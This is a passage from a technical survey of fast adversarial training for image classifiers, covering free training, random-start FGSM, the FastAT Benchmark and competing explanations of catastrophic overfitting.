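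The earlier PGD training by Kannan and colleagues had also needed dozens of GPUs. Few research groups had access to that much hardware, so it was hard for others to check or improve on the results.

### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that ordinary training already does most of the work of an attack step. The backward pass starts at the loss and moves through the layers towards the input, computing the gradient for each layer's weights on the way. Continuing it to the pixels gives the input gradient at almost no extra cost. Their method, free adversarial training, uses both gradients:

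1. Start with a perturbation δ of zero.
2. Add δ to a batch of images and run one round, which yields the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
3. Update the weights with the first gradient.
4. Move δ by ε in the direction of the signs of the second, and clip it to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the batch has had m rounds, then take the next batch and keep the current δ.

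Shafahi and colleagues run m rounds of training on each batch so that each image gets more than one attack step before the program moves on. To keep the total number of rounds the same as in ordinary training, they divide the number of epochs by m. With m = 8, a schedule of 200 epochs becomes 25 passes through the data.

The perturbations are worse than those of PGD in two ways. The program computes each one against weights that it changes immediately afterward, and in the first round on a new batch, every image has a perturbation made for a different image.

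The method still worked well on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for a wide ResNet at ε = 8/255, with robust accuracy measured against 20 steps of PGD from 10 starting points.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.4% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 40.7% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
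| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 45.9% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |

With eight repeats, free training matched the robustness of PGD training in about a seventh of the time, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. On CIFAR-100, it beat 7-step PGD training in both robustness and clean accuracy.

On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on four GPUs in under 50 hours, or under 200 GPU-hours. At ε = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, it had 64.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.4% against 100-step PGD. Xie and colleagues used 6,656 GPU-hours, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they trained a larger network at ε = 16 on attacks aimed at a random wrong class.

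A direct comparison at ε = 4 was less favourable to free training. Free training of the ResNet-50 reached 31.8% robust accuracy, while training with only two PGD steps reached 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long. Free training of a larger network, ResNet-152, reached 36.0% and took about 2.4 times as long as free training of the ResNet-50. The larger network therefore gained nearly as much accuracy as the better attack, in somewhat less time.

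### FGSM from a random start

Free training takes full-sized FGSM steps, yet its networks resist PGD, and networks trained on ordinary FGSM don't. Wong and colleagues suspected that the starting point made the difference. Ordinary FGSM always starts from the clean image, while free training starts from whatever perturbation the last round left behind. If any start away from the clean image is good enough, random noise should do as well:

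δ₀ drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε] for each pixel value,
δ = Clip( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ₀, y)) ), with α = 1.25ε.

The attack and the weight update take one round each.

With ε = 8 and α = 10, a pixel with a positive gradient ends at the limit of 8 if its random start is −2 or higher, which happens 62.5% of the time. Otherwise it ends between 2 and 8. With α = 16, every pixel would end at the limit, as in ordinary FGSM.

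The method resembles Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM, which took a random step of ε/2 and then a gradient step of ε/2, and which had not made networks robust to PGD. When Wong and colleagues trained with their version of R+FGSM on MNIST at ε = 0.3, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. With a uniform random start and a full-sized gradient step, it averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

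Wong and colleagues suggest that R+FGSM failed because its examples never contain changes between zero and ε. That can't be the whole explanation, because free training as described above also produces only changes of −ε, 0 and ε.

Because earlier FGSM training had hidden weaknesses, two small MNIST networks were checked with an exact method that can prove no allowed change to an image causes an error. At ε = 0.1, it proved 96.8% of test images safe for the network trained with random-start FGSM and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. The CIFAR-10 networks were too large for this check.

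### Separating the savings

Wong and colleagues combined the faster attack with two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition to train ordinary networks quickly. The first is a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum, then falls back to zero. It let networks reach good accuracy in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The second, mixed precision, does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which is much faster on newer GPUs.

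Neither technique depends on adversarial examples, so both can also speed up PGD training. All the networks in the table were trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps, original settings* | 87.3% | 45.8% | 4,966 |
| PGD, 7 steps, fast settings | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |
| Free, m = 8, original settings* | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
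| Free, m = 8, fast settings | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| FGSM from the clean image, fast settings | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |

*Accuracy as first reported, for a different network under a weaker attack. The other rows use 50 steps of PGD from 10 starting points.

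From the first row to the best random-start result, training time fell by a factor of about 400. Most of that came from changes that had nothing to do with the attack. The fast settings alone made PGD training 72 times faster. Cutting the epochs from 205 to 40 accounts for a factor of 5. The remaining factor of 14 is the time per epoch, and it combines mixed precision with a smaller network and different software. (Wong and colleagues ran the original code on their own hardware to get the 4,966 minutes.)

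Replacing PGD with random-start FGSM then made training another 5.7 times faster. Running two rounds per batch instead of eight accounts for a factor of 4, and training for 30 epochs instead of 40 accounts for most of the rest. This step lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

Wong and colleagues also measured how quickly each method could reach 45% robust accuracy with the fast settings:

| Training | Epochs | Rounds per image | Minutes |
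|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 10 | 80 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 80 | 17.4 |
| FGSM from a random start | 15 | 30 | 6.3 |

At equal robustness, training with the single-step attack was less than three times as fast as PGD training. Free training saved no time, because although each epoch took little computation, it needed eight times as many epochs.

Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took 12.1 hours with random-start FGSM and 52.2 hours with free training on the same four-GPU machine. Mixed precision cut training time by only 17%. More of the saving came from using 15 epochs and from training on smaller images at first. Both methods reached about 43% robust accuracy at ε = 2, but free training had higher clean accuracy, at 64.4% compared with 60.9%.

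Random-start FGSM training is also sensitive to step size. Raising it from 10/255 to 16/255 cut robust accuracy from 46.1% to zero, because the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples the attack produced.

### Cheaper multi-step attacks

Some methods keep several attack steps but reduce the computation they need. A change to the pixels reaches the rest of the network only through the first layer. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) explains that YOPO uses an approximation based on that layer to avoid a backward pass through the whole network at every step. In a comparison by Shafahi and colleagues on the same network design, YOPO and free training both reached 48.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD.

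Another option is to attack fewer images. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a method that can attack only 20% of the training images. On CIFAR-100, it took 16.0 minutes, compared with 36.6 for full PGD training and 8.1 for ordinary training. If the time added by the attacks were proportional to the number of attacked images, it would have taken 13.8 minutes. Selecting the images presumably accounts for the other 2.2 minutes. The method also had higher robust accuracy than full PGD training.

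*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients* removes the attack steps and computes one gradient for the weights through a forward pass that requires more computation. An epoch takes about as long as an epoch of PGD training with three attack steps, so the method saves time only over PGD training with more steps.

### The FastAT Benchmark

By the mid-2020s, researchers had proposed more than twenty fast methods, but the results were hard to compare because the papers used different networks, training schedules and data. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, tested over ten of the methods and found that robustness still tended to rise with training time. Single-step training from random starts took 51 minutes and reached 42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. A version that generated the starting points with a second network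 took 83 minutes and reached 47.9%.

The FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao published in April 2026, trains more than twenty methods for 100 epochs each, with the same network and learning-rate schedule and no outside data. Every fast method also uses weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. After training, the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against 10-step PGD on a small set of held-out images. The published results are averages over three runs.

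The table shows results for selected methods on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs. Figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Method | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Seconds | AutoAttack, Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds | Memory, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 | 4.6 GB |
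| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 15,309 | 6.6 GB |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 11,463 | 4.6 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 11,200 | 18.6 GB |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 35,944 | 6.8 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8,163 | 4.6 GB |
| Free | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 | 13.51 ± 0.12% | 8,293 | 4.6 GB |
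| FGSM from a random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 8,129 | 4.6 GB |

LIET, which avoids the collapse by removing label information during training, came within half a point of PGD on CIFAR-10 in 37% of the time and matched it on Tiny-ImageNet in 40% of the time. N-FGSM, which starts from stronger noise, took 28% of PGD's time on CIFAR-10 but lost 2.7 points.

On CIFAR-10, most of the fast methods beat PGD training that doesn't use weight averaging, but they all use averaging, so the fair comparison is PGD training with averaging.

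Single-step training isn't always faster than PGD training. GradAlign was slower on Tiny-ImageNet because it computes an added penalty for differences between the gradients at nearby points. NuAT's robust accuracy nearly matched that of PGD training on CIFAR-10 but was about half as high on Tiny-ImageNet.

FGSM-PGI needs extra memory because it starts each attack from perturbations saved in earlier epochs. Storing a four-byte number for every pixel value of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 0.6 GB. FGSM-PGI also stores a running average of past gradients, so it should need about 1.2 GB more than N-FGSM, and the measured difference was 1.15 GB. For the full ImageNet training set at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, a single set of perturbations would take about 770 GB. For large transformer models, *Sparse Fine-Tuning* describes methods that save memory by training only small added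 modules.

Failed runs can be hard to see in the averages. ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce those figures. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the standard deviation was only 3.5 points, so the failure would probably not have shown up in the check used to select the final network. Random-start FGSM training also varied widely between runs, while PGD training was stable on all three datasets.

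Pan and Yao also wrote LIET, with two coauthors. They chose the benchmark's settings and reimplemented the competing methods themselves, but they published the code so others can check the results. A study by You and Lee, who had no part in LIET, did not test it but found similar results for other methods. FGSM-PGI reached 48.4% accuracy under AutoAttack after 0.89 hours of training, and 10-step PGD reached 48.3% after 2.34 hours. N-FGSM reached 45.2%.

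### Tuning and unfamiliar data

The benchmark measures the time for one training run with settings that already work. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SORA* that many fast methods require a lot of hidden computation for tuning, because their settings need adjusting for each new dataset or network. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results, one PGD run takes as long as 3.6 runs of N-FGSM or 2.7 runs of LIET. Trying four settings of N-FGSM therefore takes longer than one PGD run, which cancels the saving unless PGD needs tuning too.

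They tested fast methods on two sets of small medical images as well as on the usual photographs. On one of them, TissueMNIST, N-FGSM was almost as robust as 10-step PGD, with 48.2% under AutoAttack compared with 48.6%. On the other, PathMNIST, the gap was enormous:

| Training on PathMNIST | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 77.6% | 50.7% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.5% | 40.8% |
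| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% |
| Free | 70.4% | 31.6% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% |
| FGSM from a random start | 60.3% | 1.0% |

SORA, the method proposed by Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the size of its single attack step to the curvature of the loss. It was the most robust of the single-step methods here, but 15 points behind 10-step PGD. They also searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without performing much worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. They accept that multi-step training may be the better choice when computing time matters little. Even when it does matter, two PGD steps take only three rounds per batch instead of two, and on PathMNIST the extra round added at least five points of robust accuracy.

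## Catastrophic overfitting: the sudden collapse of single-step training

A network in single-step training can become more robust for many epochs and then lose nearly all of its robustness within one. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting in 2020. The network overfits to the training attack and not to the training images. It resists FGSM on new images as well, but multi-step attacks defeat it. (Attack sizes in this section are on the 0-to-255 scale.)

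### One run, before and after the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 through FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. For more than 20 epochs, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack on the network as PGD. The average loss under PGD never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%. Around epoch 23, this changed within a single epoch:

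| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment (defined below) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A developer who measured accuracy only against the training attack would have seen it double. The network had reached the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described, but it had actually been fairly robust beforehand.

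Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment and saved the weights every 25 batches. The collapse took about 75 batches. About 16% of the previously robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These were mostly images that the network had classified correctly by a small margin, and images failed in a similar order in a second training run.

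A weak multi-step test can miss the collapse. When Pan attacked the network with three steps of size 2, the network's accuracy rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating it.

### Gradient alignment and the GradAlign penalty

FGSM finds the worst allowed change if the input gradient is the same everywhere within the allowed range. To measure how close a network comes to this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

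alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y) ), with each ηᵢ drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε].

In the three-pixel example from the introduction to the attacks, the gradient was (0.02, −0.06, 0.01) at the clean image and (0.02, 0.04, 0.01) after a step of 5. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is −0.65, so the first is a poor guide to how the loss changes near the second point.

Networks start training with well-aligned gradients, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first. The ResNet-18's gradient alignment began at 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a one-layer convolutional network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5 for any ε, if it has enough filters and the image has enough patches.

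Training can destroy this alignment even in a one-layer network with four filters, which collapsed in the same way at ε = 10. One of its filters had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. On clean images the filter's output was mostly negative, so the ReLU units after it were off. Slight noise switched nearly half of them on, and the gradient changed direction. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In the ResNet-18, the researchers could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse.

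Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y) ) ].

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients, so the network cannot lower it just by making the gradients smaller. Reducing the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient computation, so training takes about three times as long as FGSM training.

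On CIFAR-10, all the methods in the comparison did about equally well up to ε = 6. Beyond that, plain FGSM training collapsed. FGSM training with a random start worked up to ε = 9, but its robust accuracy was zero at ε = 10. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, at larger values of ε. Networks trained with GradAlign did not collapse even at ε = 32, or when training ran for 200 epochs.

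In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three networks with GradAlign at ε = 16, and all three collapsed. Different training settings may explain why GradAlign did worse here than in earlier experiments, but if so, the penalty prevents collapse only when its strength suits the settings.

ImageNet also behaved differently from CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at ε = 2 or 4, even with plain FGSM. At ε = 6, FGSM training with a random start collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of the usual pattern. They did not have the computing power to repeat these runs.

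A drop in alignment between gradients or attack directions can be an early sign of collapse. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient used by the attack with the gradient at the attacked image. The weight update already does almost all the computation needed for the second gradient. In one run, this measure began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. Pan compared the directions of the training attack and PGD, and found that the cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Checking only once per epoch would usually be too late.

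### Does a random start work by adding variety?

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps by making the training examples more varied, since plain FGSM only reaches the corners of the box of allowed changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD and then pushing every pixel's change out to −ε or +ε, whichever was nearer. Training on these corner examples gave 50.64% robust accuracy, averaged over five runs, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training evidently works without examples from inside the box.

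They propose instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation smaller. For a uniform random start followed by a step of size α and clipping, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) ).

With ε = 8 and the recommended α = 10, this is 7.1. With α = 16 it is 8, the same as for plain FGSM, and the network Wong and colleagues trained with that step size had no robustness. A smaller perturbation stays closer to the region where the gradient is accurate.

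If the size of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do as well as FGSM with a random start. With a step of 7, plain FGSM reached 45.35% robust accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. All three figures come from networks saved before any collapse.

Mądry and colleagues explained label leaking as overfitting to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces. For any given weights, FGSM produces one fixed example per image whether the step is 7 or 8, yet training with a step of 7 gave a much more robust network. So a narrow set does not cause the failure by itself, and the step must also be long enough to jump over the region where the image would fool the network. The corner experiment is weaker evidence against their explanation, because ten-step PGD from random starts can reach many different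 corners for the same image.

### N-FGSM and varied step sizes

The size explanation runs into trouble with N-FGSM, a method from 2022 that uses more noise and no clipping:

x′ = x + η, with each ηᵢ drawn uniformly from [−kε, kε],
x_adv = x′ + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x′, y)).

If the noise is independent of the gradient signs, the root-mean-square change per pixel is ε√(1 + k²/3), which is larger than ε for any amount of noise and about 1.5ε for k = 2. Yet N-FGSM collapsed less readily than random-start FGSM in the CIFAR-10 comparisons described earlier. The explanation also fails if the step is measured from the noisy image, where the method computes the gradient, because that step still has the full size ε. Noise must therefore also help in some other way.

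Teymourian and colleagues argue that the variety of perturbations does matter. They attacked a collapsed network, trained at ε = 8, with FGSM steps of many sizes. Its accuracy was high against a step of 6 and low against a step of 2, and the reverse was true for steps in the opposite direction. They call this epsilon overfitting. It resembles what Kurakin and colleagues saw in 2016, when networks trained at one fixed ε resisted only attacks of that size.

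Results for their own method, SORA, only partly support the argument. SORA adapts the step size to curvature and also varies it randomly from pixel to pixel. On PathMNIST, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 45.4% without the random variation, and to 17.2% without the adaptation to curvature. Choosing a suitable step length seems to matter much more than varying it randomly, which is closer to the view of Andriushchenko and Flammarion.

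Mehouachi and Jabari observed in *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that, with small perturbations, the collapse occurs mainly under max-norm limits and much less under L2 limits. Their method adjusts the norm during training according to how concentrated the gradient is in a few pixels, without adding noise or a penalty.

### Self-fitting

Curvature alone does not explain why an FGSM perturbation would help the network find the right answer, as happens in label leaking. He et al. propose that the network learns to recognise information that its own gradient puts into the perturbation, including the label the attacker used. They call this self-fitting.

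To test for label leaking, researchers gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and counted how often the network predicted that label. An ordinary network would match a random label 10% of the time without an attack, and less often after one, because FGSM moves the image away from the label it is given. Collapsed networks matched it about 40% of the time after training at ε = 8 and more than 90% of the time after training at ε = 16. When the researchers increased the step size on a single image, short steps fooled the network, but near the full ε it output whichever of the ten labels the attack had used.

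Much of this ability depended on a single channel, the output of one filter in the first layer. In a collapsed ResNet-18, He and colleagues removed the channel whose output varied most across images:

| Collapsed network, ε = 8 | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|
| All 64 first-layer channels | 99.3% |
| One channel removed | 13.0% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 76%, changing by only 0.4 points. In a network that had not collapsed, removing the corresponding channel changed accuracy under FGSM by less than 3 points.

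The channel let the network recognise FGSM perturbations, but removing it did not restore robustness, and accuracy under PGD stayed near zero. Robustness returned only when training continued, and the network collapsed again after some epochs.

On this account, GradAlign works because it stops the network from responding to the perturbation separately from the image. He et al. report that aligning the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at the FGSM image did not prevent collapse, and suggest that the network can still use the information in the FGSM image. This result does not rule out the simpler curvature account, because the gradients can match at the clean and FGSM images while the loss curves between them.

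They also produced collapses in multi-step training. At ε = 16 with a step size of 12 or more, adding more steps did not help. This finding fits both accounts, because long steps can jump over harmful regions no matter how many the attack takes.

### Removing the label information

If the perturbation contains label information, removing that information should prevent the collapse. LIET tries to do this, and its results in the FastAT Benchmark came close to those of PGD training. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025), which introduced LIET, reports that after a collapse, label information from some images carries over to others. Adding a perturbation made for one image makes the network more likely to give a different image the intended label.

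LIET uses this to estimate the information and counteract it:

1. For each class, compute the FGSM perturbation of a plain grey image with that class as its label. The image shows nothing, so the pattern reflects only the network's weights and the label.
2. Add the pattern for the true class to each training image, or subtract it, at random.
3. Compute the FGSM gradient at the shifted image and use it to make the training example.
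4. Train on the example with softened labels, and penalise differences between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images.

The random sign makes the class pattern a less reliable clue to the answer.

At ε = 16, LIET reached 25.2% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as PGD training with weight averaging (25.1%). Clean accuracy was much lower, at 52.7% compared with 71.1%. Random-start FGSM training gave no robustness at this ε.

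It is harder to tell how much of this is due to removing label information. The developers measured how well the pattern from a grey image worked on other images. The score appears to be the share of those images that the network then gave the intended label. It was 44% at ε = 16, with large differences between runs, and 10.5% at ε = 8, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Networks collapse at ε = 8 too, so information that carries over between images cannot be the whole cause. The penalty in step 4 may also contribute, since Pan found that a similar penalty kept training stable when used without the other parts of a more complex method.

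### Class-specific triggers

Zhao and colleagues compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger pattern to some of the training images so that the network later gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. The collapse is closer to a variant in which every training image carries a faint pattern specific to its true class. A network trained on such images learns the patterns and may hardly learn to classify clean images. In adversarial training, the attack would supply the patterns.

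To test for such triggers, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the FGSM perturbations for each class. They then added a loss term that favours perturbations that differ from their class average. They based a second remedy on work on backdoors planted in a network's weights. Collapsed networks had some weights far from the average size in their layer, so they penalised these outliers. The table shows the final ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16.

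| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With the penalty on class patterns | 73.3% | 44.2% | 21.0% | 14.8% |
| With the penalty on outlying weights | 74.8% | 46.8% | 22.7% | 15.7% |

Both penalties prevented collapse, but ordinary L2 regularisation, which pushes all weights towards zero, did not. One epoch of training on clean images could also restore a collapsed network, as it can for some backdoored networks, but the network tended to collapse again.

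Zhao and colleagues say the first result confirms that the triggers exist. But a penalty on FGSM perturbations also constrains the input gradients, so it may work by changing the shape of the loss, as GradAlign does.

Some of their other measurements fit the trigger account poorly. Perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart in a healthy network but overlapped almost completely in a collapsed one. Perturbations within a class also varied more in FGSM training than in PGD training. Strong class triggers should have produced the opposite in both cases. Zhao and colleagues respond that the triggers are weak and make up only a small part of the perturbation. This is possible, since a network can learn to use a faint signal, but they have not yet isolated a trigger or used one to cause a collapse.

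### Is this the same effect as label leaking?

The random-label test most clearly links self-fitting to label leaking. A network that outputs whatever label the attacker used is reading the label from the perturbation, as Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016. The collapsed network of He and colleagues also shows the original anomaly of higher accuracy on FGSM examples (99.3%) than on clean images (75.9%). At ε = 16, self-fitting looks like an extreme form of label leaking.

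The match is weaker at ε = 8, where networks predicted the random label used in the attack about 40% of the time. They gave the right answer far more often when the attack used the true label, so the image itself must still have contributed to most of those right answers.

A network can also collapse without showing the anomaly. The random-start network in the table above had zero accuracy under PGD, but FGSM still lowered its accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%.

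Catastrophic overfitting and label leaking seem best treated as overlapping effects. In both, the loss curves so sharply that a single long step produces a harmless perturbation. Catastrophic overfitting is the accompanying collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks, while label leaking is the extra accuracy a network can gain when the perturbation reveals the correct label. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* describes the collapse more generally, as an imbalance between the attack and the weight updates that respond to it.

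### Weight drift and the reset

Pan looked at how the weights move during a collapse. Alongside the current weights w, the program kept a running average,

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w,

which mostly reflects the last few thousand updates. Both versions went through the collapse of a plain FGSM run at ε = 8, and the current weights changed sharply within 100 batches:

| Current weights | Before | After 100 more batches |
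|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

Pan then measured networks along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, w̄ + t(w − w̄) for t between 0 and 1, and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the line. After the collapse, moving along the line removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, most sharply at t between about 0.6 and 0.8.

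In Pan's explanation, the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss. Gradient descent corrects a change in the weights only if it raises the loss, so it doesn't reverse this drift. Random differences between batches keep moving the weights, and averaging cancels much of that movement.

A simple remedy may be to test the current weights after each epoch with ten-step PGD on held-out images, and to replace them with their running average if accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value so far. Training can include at most five of these resets, at least three epochs apart.

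Pan applied the reset to a new single-step method that uses two penalties for differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and ended with about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, none collapsed, and the four runs averaged 50.45%, about the same as PGD training with weight averaging. The new method did slightly better than PGD training on CIFAR-100 (27.15% vs. 26.90%) and Tiny-ImageNet (20.47% vs. 19.77%).

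The evidence for the reset comes mostly from one training run. Only one of the four protected CIFAR-10 runs triggered it, three or four times (the paper gives both figures), and none of the CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet runs behind those averages did. Another run collapsed without protection but finished at 50.40% with protection and no resets, so something else must have prevented the collapse. Pan notes that small changes in the random numbers can change which runs collapse. With no collapses in only four runs, the true collapse rate could still statistically be as high as 53%.

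For the run that did trigger it, the controls are convincing:

| Rule for resetting | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| After a fall of 8 points | 50.61% |
| After a fall of 10 points, which came one epoch later | 7.94% |
| At epoch 18, whatever the accuracy | 49.99% |

Resetting the network early enough recovered it, even when the program ignored the accuracy test. Resetting it one epoch later failed because the damage had already affected the running average too much.

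In the CIFAR-10 runs of the FastAT Benchmark that collapsed, the average later collapsed too in 4 of 11 cases. On CIFAR-100, it did so in all nine cases that Pan could trace. The reset also relies on held-out images to detect collapse, but one collapsed network kept a high score on them while losing its robustness on test images.

The reset does not rescue plain FGSM training either, which ended at 38.3% accuracy, about the same as in the benchmark without resets. Pan explains that the weights there drift steadily in one direction, so their average drifts too. But the measurements of drift come from plain FGSM training, where the reset fails. The theory that drift is random and cancels itself out applies to the newer method, for which Pan did not measure the loss along the same kind of line.

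### Where the accounts conflict

The self-fitting and trigger explanations imply that training favours the collapse, because a network that recognises the perturbation gets a lower loss. In Pan's explanation, the weights drift while the loss hardly changes. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed, accuracy under the training attack doubled, which suggests that the collapse did lower the loss.

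Part of this disagreement may come from how Pan measured the loss. The training used strong label smoothing (0.4), which on the usual definition gives the true class a target probability of 64% and keeps the cross-entropy loss from falling below about 1.44. If the measured loss included the smoothing, even a large improvement on attacked images would have changed it by only a modest percentage. Measuring the cross-entropy without smoothing along the same line would show whether the loss is really flat.

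The accounts also differ on whether a few parts of the network are responsible. Removing one filter restored much of the gradient alignment in the four-filter network, and removing one channel stopped a ResNet-18 from recognising FGSM perturbations. But when Pan reset the most-changed parts of a collapsed network to their earlier values, accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. These findings are compatible if a few filters detect the perturbation while the damage to robustness is spread through the network. The channel experiment supports this explanation, since removing the channel did not restore robustness.

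Timing could show whether learning to use the label causes the collapse or results from it. He and colleagues ran the random-label test once per epoch and found that the score kept rising after the collapse, which hints that the network mainly learns to use the label afterwards. But the collapse takes 75 batches, so one test per epoch is too infrequent. Running the test every 25 batches would show whether the score starts to rise before accuracy under PGD falls.

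A more direct test would be to cause a collapse on purpose, which Zhao and colleagues suggest doing with class patterns extracted from a collapsed network. If adding these patterns to the training images made another network collapse early, and random patterns of the same size did not, that would be strong evidence for the trigger account. A second experiment would remove the true label from the attack by training with least-likely-class steps under the settings that make FGSM training collapse. If collapses were just as frequent and sudden, that would show that the attack does not need the true label to cause them.

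Researchers could test for drift by restarting training many times from one set of weights, saved shortly before a known collapse, with the batches in a different order each time. If the cause is random drift, the time of collapse should vary widely and some runs should never collapse, whereas the times should cluster if training steadily pushes the network towards collapse. Pan's three plain FGSM runs all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, which looks more like a steady push, at least for that method.

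## Lost accuracy, overfitting, and what more data and larger networks add

Multi-step training mostly avoids the sudden collapse seen in single-step training, but it still lowers clean accuracy. If training goes on too long, robust accuracy on new images also gradually declines.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, estimated the loss of clean accuracy for 186 robust networks listed on RobustBench. Among designs that also had a published accuracy after ordinary training, the robust versions were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, both at ε = 8/255, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Some robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts, but by no more than 0.4 points. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks had trained on extra data, which the ordinary ones presumably lacked, so these averages may understate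 the loss.

### Features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some of this loss may be unavoidable, because a small attack can reverse the features that give the highest clean accuracy. Their example has one strong feature that equals the label y 95% of the time and many weak, noisy ones, the same form as Tramèr and Boneh's task for max-norm and L1 attacks.

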